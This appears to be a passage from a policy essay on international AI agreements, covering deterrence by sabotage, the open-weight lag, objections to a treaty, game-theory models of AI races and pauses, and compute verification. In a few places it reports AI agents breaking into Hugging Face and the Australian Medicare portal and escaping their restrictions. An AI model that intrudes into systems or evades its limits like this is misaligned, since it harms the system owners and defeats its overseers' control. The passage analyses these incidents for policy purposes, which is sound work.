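The methods range from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers. Large data centers make good targets because they are hard to hide and need enormous amounts of electricity. Deterrence also requires less of governments than a treaty does, because they don't have to ratify a text, admit inspectors or trust each other's promises.

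However, each government would have to know what provokes an attack. AI improves through thousands of small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a poor red line, and according to Amodei it had already begun across the industry by September 2026. A government would have to attack companies doing ordinary work if it drew the line early, and might act too late if it waited.

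Training runs fail for many reasons, so it can also be difficult to tell whether a project was sabotaged, and by whom. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts at first. Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it doesn't deter people who mistake it for an accident. A third country or a criminal group could also attack an American data center and lead the United States to blame China.

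Escalation is the most serious danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence risks military conflict, and that better security could increase the risk. If companies protected their projects against hackers and saboteurs, governments could threaten only missile strikes. The security for model weights that a safety treaty would require could therefore remove milder options such as hacking and sabotage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also permits attacks, but the accused would first have time to explain, and the other parties would be asked not to retaliate. Under MAIM, governments would have to improvise those procedures during a crisis.

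Fear of sabotage might still persuade two governments to negotiate, and it could discourage them from leaving an agreement. But it is a poor substitute for a baseline, because it doesn't require companies to test models or report accidents. It also works best against large projects in known locations.

### Three months behind

A small group can restrain AI only while its members stay ahead of everyone else. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models. By that measure, on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

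Other estimates are longer. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, open or closed. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies haven't released, so the full gap is probably more than three months.

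If every closed developer had frozen its public models on December 3 and open-weight developers had kept their pace, the open-weight developers would have caught up about three months later, in early March 2027. Anthropic's six-week delay is half that lag. But overtaking the leaders would be harder than catching up, because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on answers from the leaders' models. Once they caught up, they would lose both sources of help and would need their own ideas and a lot of compute to go further.

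Including China matters more than adding another American company. A pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not cover the Chinese company Moonshot, while a US-China agreement could require the Chinese government to control what Moonshot releases next. Neither agreement could withdraw Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them, remove the safeguards and train the model further.

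A three-month gap is short but still useful for minimum safety duties. Suppose testers find that a new closed model can break into a common type of hospital software. Its developer can restrict the model and warn the software's maker, which then has about three months to fix the flaw before anyone can download a model with the same ability, or six if Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity is the better guide. After that, the duties protect people only if they also cover the developers who have caught up, so they should apply to any company whose models reach a given level of ability, not just to a list of today's leaders. Developers of open-weight models would need to test them without safeguards, because some users will remove those safeguards.

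A prohibition has much less room for error, since one developer outside the group could defeat it. The group would have to stop its own companies from publishing weights close to the prohibited level and keep everyone else from getting large numbers of chips. The right few governments could slow an outsider because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. The group would have to include the chip suppliers as well as the United States and China.

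Even then, the advantage would shrink as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a developer needed. Scher and colleagues estimated that a US-China pause might have a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. The two governments would have to use that time to bring nearly every country with a large data center into the agreement, including many that had no part in writing the rules.

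## The case against a global baseline

Opponents of a global baseline have little in common politically. The Trump administration wants to keep AI policy under national control, and some computer scientists think restricting AI development is a poor way to make society safer. Others fear the institutions that would enforce a treaty, or expect rival governments to cheat. Most still want some rules for AI, usually in national law.

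### Sovereignty and the American lead

In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In New Delhi the following February, he argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He dismissed international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination, and feared that excessive caution would hold AI back as it had nuclear power.

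The administration also distrusts the international bodies themselves. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it complained that many of their efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and that China's Communist Party has growing influence over them, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

Trump took the same position at the UN on September 22, 2026. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump compared people who fear AI to people who he said had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. The 2018 UN climate report he was referring to made no such prediction.

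In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump promised to resist attempts to control and stifle AI, but news agencies differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, in Turkish, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The IANS wording would rule out strict American laws as well as treaties.

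The administration's alternative to a treaty is to stay ahead in AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. If an American company has the better model, it can find the flaws in American software first, and rules that slow the company down would give attackers time to catch up. The administration also hopes that exporting American AI will lead other countries to adopt American standards without a negotiation.

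But a lead doesn't protect a country from its own companies' accidents. American AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal while American companies were ahead. Sovereignty is also a reason for other countries to want a treaty. Kratsios says that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. Their governments can regulate the products sold in their countries but have almost no control over what a company in San Francisco does before it releases a model. A treaty that required American companies to report break-ins would give Australia more control over its own affairs.

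The administration's actions are also less absolute than its speeches. It agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, and it intervenes in the AI industry at home. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He seems to object mainly to anyone outside the US government using such power.

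### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power even as it becomes far more capable. Organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to produce clear gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. A similar delay with AI would give people time to notice problems and correct them.

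Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They think these policies would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also expect that criminals would ignore the licenses and that governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce them.

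Restrictions could also make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on a few licensed models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Governments that relied on keeping a model secret would be unprepared if it leaked.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI. In cybersecurity, tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been free online for years. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

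In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, on whether AI's risks justify extraordinary government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, so restrictions might delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only a few months. Supporters of a treaty would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck. This answer works well for the largest training runs but less well for open-weight models, which people can run on far fewer chips than training required.

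Critics also fear that emergency controls would become permanent. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a draft bill in the US Senate would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible. If each new technology justified another set of controls, governments would end up with broad powers over what people may build and publish.

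The later essay responds to journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of the risks. He points out that AI models develop abilities even their developers didn't expect. A hospital can fix a known flaw in its software but can't prepare for an attack nobody has imagined. Resilience also requires work by thousands of organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have neglected it, partly because restricting a few companies is easier than funding and coordinating better defenses everywhere.

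The agent incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. In 2025 they thought that automated flaw-finding tended to favor defenders. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance, and they call for urgent action.

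Narayanan and Kapoor still reject the idea that an agent escaping its restrictions is catastrophic in itself. The agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm, which fits the gradual progress that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They want to make companies liable for what their agents do, invest in methods for controlling agents, and set standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

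These changes bring them closer to supporters of a binding minimum. Better defenses at a hospital may stop an agent that has already escaped, but they don't make its developer more careful. Governments need rules for that, covering what companies do before release, and the remaining question is whether those rules should be international.

Some scientists also object to apocalyptic warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone before 2030. Later that month, members of the UN's scientific panel on AI criticized such language, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa complained that people treat AI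 as either about to kill everyone or not worth worrying about.

Neither of them was quoted as opposing an agreement. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and supports an agreement, asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. According to Borenstein, a panel report that month described the potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm as slight but real. Governments regularly pay to reduce small risks of very large losses, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether they should pay to reduce this one.

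### Licenses and incumbents

Kratsios argues that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". If testing, security and paperwork cost a licensed developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the licensing requirement because it would hold back smaller rivals.

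A license that required developers to withdraw a faulty model or monitor its users would also amount to a ban on publishing weights.

Restrictions on access can concentrate power even without a license. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticizes Anthropic and the US government for tightly restricting access to Mythos. It argues that these restrictions leave control of AI with a few companies, while Washington and the industry spend too little on protecting the systems that attackers would target.

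Careful drafting could remove much of the burden on small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that American law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A treaty that did the same would exempt the start-up with $40 million in revenue. Ball went on to work in the White House office that Kratsios directs, so the idea is not confined to supporters of regulation.

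*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. Most small models could probably remain open under this system. An open-weight developer near the frontier could still lose the right to publish its best models, and if those models are dangerous, no wording of the agreement can avoid this.

Rejecting a treaty would also leave power over AI with the people who hold it now. UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He wants governments to agree on limits for that reason.

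### Policing the world's computers

A body strong enough to restrain every AI developer might itself be dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a general version of this warning in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died, because the next leaders loosened control. People in both countries could also see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He worried that fear of other catastrophes would persuade people to accept one.

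Nick Bostrom starts from the opposite danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might destroy any civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had been as easy as baking sand in a microwave. Among billions of people, some would have made one and used it. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology might survive only with very effective policing and global governance. In an extreme case, everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones. He recognizes that such a system could serve a tyrant and doesn't recommend building it now.

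For AI, the dispute depends largely on how many people could build a dangerous system. If building one takes an enormous data center, inspectors can watch a limited number of buildings and leave everyone else alone. If it takes only a few chips, Bostrom's argument leads toward monitoring ordinary people, and Caplan's warning becomes much more relevant.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves anyone with 16 H100 chips or fewer unmonitored. If algorithms keep improving at the rate they estimate, after about two and a half years a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. The treaty's authorities would then have to monitor far more people or prevent that progress. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent it, but enforcing the ban would require officials to monitor scientists as well as chips.

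A modest baseline needs much less power. Trager and colleagues propose a certifying organization that nobody could use to shut down the world's data centers, though a repressive government could still misuse its own regulator.

### Unequal compliance

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful. He expected the United States and China to conclude that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each would then be tempted by breakout, a rapid push to a prohibited capability before the other could respond, and would fear that its rival was tempted too.

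The treaty would be more unequal if one side could cheat more easily. An American company that trained a forbidden model would have to hide it from employees, journalists, shareholders and courts. China's government controls the press and the courts and could order a laboratory to keep quiet, so identical duties might restrain the two countries very differently.

But openness doesn't make a country a reliable partner. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Chinese leaders could doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. Cheating also does less damage when a country benefits from keeping its own commitment. If American companies protect their model weights and Chinese companies don't, the Americans are still safer from theft. Under a compute cap, by contrast, each country's sacrifice is worthwhile only if the other makes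 it too.

### What opponents offer instead

Countries can act under their own laws without waiting for others. By early November 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns investigators against treating the agents as rogue actors, since doing so could help OpenAI's defense by drawing attention away from how its managers designed and supervised the system.

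Congress could also set rules in advance. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that OpenAI supports mandatory independent verification under the proposed FRONTIER Act. Many frontier companies are American, so one US law could cover much of the frontier. But it would not apply to a Chinese developer working in China, and a later Congress could repeal it.

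Liability, which Kapoor and Narayanan favor, doesn't need a treaty either. Kratsios announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry develop secure and open technical standards for agents. Industry can update such standards faster than governments can amend a treaty, though companies may write them to suit themselves.

The most distinctive alternative is public investment in defense. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay recommends using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws in other systems as well as in tech companies' products. For biology, it suggests asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in existing controls. RAND argues that a country good at managing AI risks might gain an advantage over its rivals, which would give governments a selfish reason to pay for such work.

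Some of these defenses would work better with an international minimum standard. If a DNA company in one country refuses a suspicious order, the buyer can try a company in another country that doesn't screen its customers. A common screening rule would close that gap without restricting AI developers.

### Objections to any baseline

Many of these arguments are about a particular design. A treaty could instead impose only one duty, to warn an affected government within three days of discovering that an AI agent has broken into a computer system in its country. It would need no world regulator and little paperwork, and it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor already favor transparency requirements. A government that reported honestly while its rival kept quiet would be somewhat embarrassed and might reveal a weakness, but it wouldn't fall behind in AI development.

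All four arguments apply much more strongly to a compute cap or a worldwide licensing system. Either would limit what the leading country can build, restrict access to AI and require strong enforcement, and anyone who cheated successfully could gain a great deal.

One objection does apply to the three-day rule. Opponents may accept the rule but expect its institutions to acquire more power later. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about national controls when they ask supporters of restrictions to specify where they would stop. The suspicion is reasonable, since some supporters of a prohibition want modest agreements because these would prepare the way for stricter ones. A treaty could require each state's separate consent to any new duty, as framework conventions usually do with protocols. This would reassure a government that feared losing control, but it would also let that government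 refuse stricter duties that later became necessary.

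## Would rival states gain from keeping an agreement?

Whether a government would benefit from cheating on a treaty depends on how much it could gain by racing alone and on whether its rival would notice in time to respond. Some opponents of a treaty expect governments to cheat because they believe the cheater would benefit.

### A two-state example

Suppose two equally matched states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each state's payoff is a score for how good the outcome is for it. If both show restraint, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because racing is expensive and dangerous. If only one races, it gets 5 because it wins a large lead, and the other gets 0.

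| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival restrains, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unmonitored promise to restrain doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it.

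Racing alone might instead be worth only 3, perhaps because the state could lose control of what it builds. A state that trusts its rival would then prefer restraint, since mutual restraint is worth 4, but one that expects its rival to race would still race. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 - p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above two thirds. Two governments that both wanted an agreement would still race if each were only 60% sure that the other would hold back.

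Monitoring can make restraint worthwhile even when racing alone is worth 5. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state in time with probability d, after which both states race and get 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 - d) + 2d, or 5 - 3d, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so it is better when d is above one third. Inspection can be far from perfect because a state gains only 1 if it cheats successfully and loses 2 if it is caught.

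Trust still matters, because a state that expects its rival to cheat may want to cheat too. If inspectors catch half of all violations, each state does better by complying only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will comply. If they catch 90%, it needs to be only about 11% sure.

Governments also make these choices repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), explains why this threat may be weaker for AI. In its model, the game ends with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking at most economic and military tasks. The sooner a state expects AGI, the less it has to fear from later punishment.

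### What moves the payoffs

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that accelerates has a better chance of reaching AGI first, but its haste imposes an expected cost on both countries. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The country gains 20% of the difference between 10 and 4, or 1.2. If the expected cost of haste is below 1.2, a country does better by accelerating even when its rival is cautious, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is higher, each does better by staying cautious as long as the other does, and they are in an assurance game.

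The winner's share of the prize matters as much as the danger. If the country that came second could copy or buy most of the technology and end up with 8, a country would gain only 0.4 by accelerating. A much smaller danger would then be enough to make joint restraint stable.

The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* focuses on the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, being the only side to build superintelligence stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect these thresholds, but it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

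Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also account for the size of the lead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Their formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched countries when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

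If one country is ahead, it will probably win anyway and so has less reason to take risks, while the other may have little chance unless it takes them. The leader might therefore pause while the follower races. When the countries are nearly level, both are tempted to race, and Roussel and colleagues find that this is when racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition. The team's 15% figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers.

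Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when everyone shares the harm, competitors may race no matter how large the harm is. The two-state example suggests how. Suppose racing became so dangerous that a state got -98 if both raced and -100 if only its rival did. A state that was certain its rival would race would still race, accepting -98, because holding back would mean giving up the prize without becoming safe.

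Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would increase the risk of both war and loss of control. States that put survival first would then face a problem of trust, and could cooperate. This is compatible with the grimmer result, because a shared danger makes joint restraint more valuable but doesn't give a state any assurance that its rival will hold back.

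In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, and find that either racing or restraint can result. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high risk a race can't last. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

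### When information raises the danger

Sharing information can make a race more dangerous, even though it seems like a way to build trust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

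The teams' behavior depends partly on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Take two teams with that level of enmity and abilities anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% |
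| Only their own ability | 33% |
| Every team's ability | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. When the teams know everyone's ability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

However, when enmity is low and ability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's ability than if they know only their own. Increasing the number of teams from two to five also raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%, even when no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. This supports starting an agreement with a few states, provided that others can't easily join the race.

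These results don't show that inspections would be harmful, because the teams in the model can't make an agreement or respond to one another's choices, and they learn about ability, not compliance. Confirming that a rival had stopped training would be reassuring, but an inspector who also revealed that the rival was a month from a breakthrough might restart the race. Inspectors should therefore report as little as possible about what each side can do, although some duties, such as sharing test results, make that difficult.

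*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. But faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't restart once they stop and aren't sure their rival is rational. If the firms trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Restraint becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

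### How long a pause could last

An agreement that benefits both countries when they sign it may not do so two years later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind.

The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the rate of diffusion to match them.

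Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap stays the same. But the follower could secretly resume work. If it does so at the start, the leader has 12 months to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, however, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later would therefore catch up sooner and leave the leader less time to respond.

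Gan's payoffs have the same order as those in the prisoner's dilemma above. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, cooperation 2.5, an open race 1, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Inspectors need about a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, close to the one third in the simpler example.

That chance costs more to achieve as the time to respond shrinks, because inspectors have to find violations faster. Each country accepts the agreement only if cooperation, after paying for the monitoring, is worth more than the 1 it would get from racing.

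| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring | Would both countries accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

After the follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

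An agreement could last longer if it also required the follower to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% risk assumed under cooperation, lowering it to 6.8%. This makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement can last until month 25.5.

Halving the cost of monitoring, without the extra safety research, extends the result to month 31.8. The model stops applying then, but cooperation doesn't fail. A little over four months of the planned pause remain at that point, which is as long as a secret project would need to catch up. If the follower started one any later, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, the countries would reject the agreement from the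 start.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. Fairly small changes to the assumptions move the dates a long way. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a violation, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. It would fall by the same amount if compute doubled every three months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost, but an agreement would be possible at half that cost.

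The model also requires the leader to carry out its threat to race if it catches cheating. Greater danger makes cooperation more valuable, but it can also make the leader too afraid of a race for that threat to be credible. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only until month 10.4.

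Gan treats it as a serious loss in itself when the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, however, the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. A government that cared only about who reached that stage first would have less to fear from a secret advance by the follower.

Deterring a secret advance is also different from preventing one. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which by Gan's figures would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A 68% chance of success may be acceptable if a violation would only make a country lose its lead, but it is much harder to accept if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

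Gan's result is more reliable about the trend than about the dates. If countries keep adding chips during a pause, later violations will leave less time to respond, so an inspection schedule that works in the first year may be too slow in the third. In the model, the time to respond stops shrinking if the supply of chips stops growing, so a long pause would be easier to sustain if the parties limited new chips as well as training.

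### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Trump has stressed the benefits of leading in AI more than the dangers. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi called for human control of AI at the summit later that month and again in Shenzhen. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is hard for them to take aggressive action together because they value AI for global competition.

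Xi's appeals for cooperation and Trump's enthusiasm for winning don't show which game the governments are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state wants its rival to hold back, so a leader who planned to race might still call for cooperation, especially if his country were behind. In an assurance game, a leader would gladly stop if he trusted his rival to stop too, but will race if he doesn't.

American policy on chips is also ambiguous. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, but kept strict controls on the most advanced ones. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that by November the United States was imposing new curbs, which analysts saw as a test of its fragile truce with China.

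Chip controls could make a later agreement safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half to respond to a secret advance. But if the controls led both countries to expect the leader to win a race, the follower would gain less from an agreement that preserved the current balance. If the leader expected to have 55% of the control after a race instead of half, cooperation would end at month 10.8.

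Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. That evidence is dated, since Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Public concern also changes a government's choices only if its leaders share it or fear the voters.

The two governments might also want different things. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models, and China more focused on spreading their use. A limit on the largest training runs would then restrict China less. But one reluctant government is enough to prevent an unmonitored agreement. If racing alone is worth 5 to Washington and 3 to Beijing, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race because it expects this.

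Some company leaders have described something closer to an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither Trump nor Xi appears to have said publicly that he would stop if the other did.

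A conditional offer that required a sacrifice would reveal more than another speech. Washington could delay one large training run, let Chinese inspectors confirm the delay, and offer to extend it if Beijing did the same. If Beijing believed the inspectors and still sped up, that would suggest it saw a prisoner's dilemma. If it matched the delay even where nobody could check, it would probably be in an assurance game. Either government could try a smaller test in the AI dialogue by reporting an embarrassing incident and seeing whether the other later does the same.

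Negotiators may not need to settle first how much a state would gain by racing alone. In the two-state example, any chance of detection above one third makes restraint worthwhile when racing alone is worth 5, and the same monitoring is also enough when it is worth 3. But negotiators would need to know whether inspectors could find a secret project before it succeeded.

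## Could compliance be verified?

Inspectors could already check, roughly, whether companies report incidents and test their models. They couldn't yet confirm that a rival's data centers were obeying a limit on training, and a ban on research would be even harder to check.

How hard it is to verify compliance depends mostly on what inspectors need to know. They need a company's records to check a reporting duty, and access to the model to check a testing duty. To check a cap on training compute, they need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. To check a research ban, they would have to know what thousands of scientists are working on, including ideas only sketched on a whiteboard.

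Records are the easiest of these to obtain, but a company can leave things out of them. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI found it in its own records and wrote to the government. An inspector could compare a company's incident reports with its internal logs. Scher mentions a signed digital ledger of a company's code for later audit. A similar ledger of what its agents did would show whether anyone had altered the logs, but it couldn't show an event that the company never logged.

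### Counting compute

Most plans for verifying a cap begin with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) bases this approach on frontier AI's need for huge amounts of compute and the detectability of large-scale development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds that chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms.

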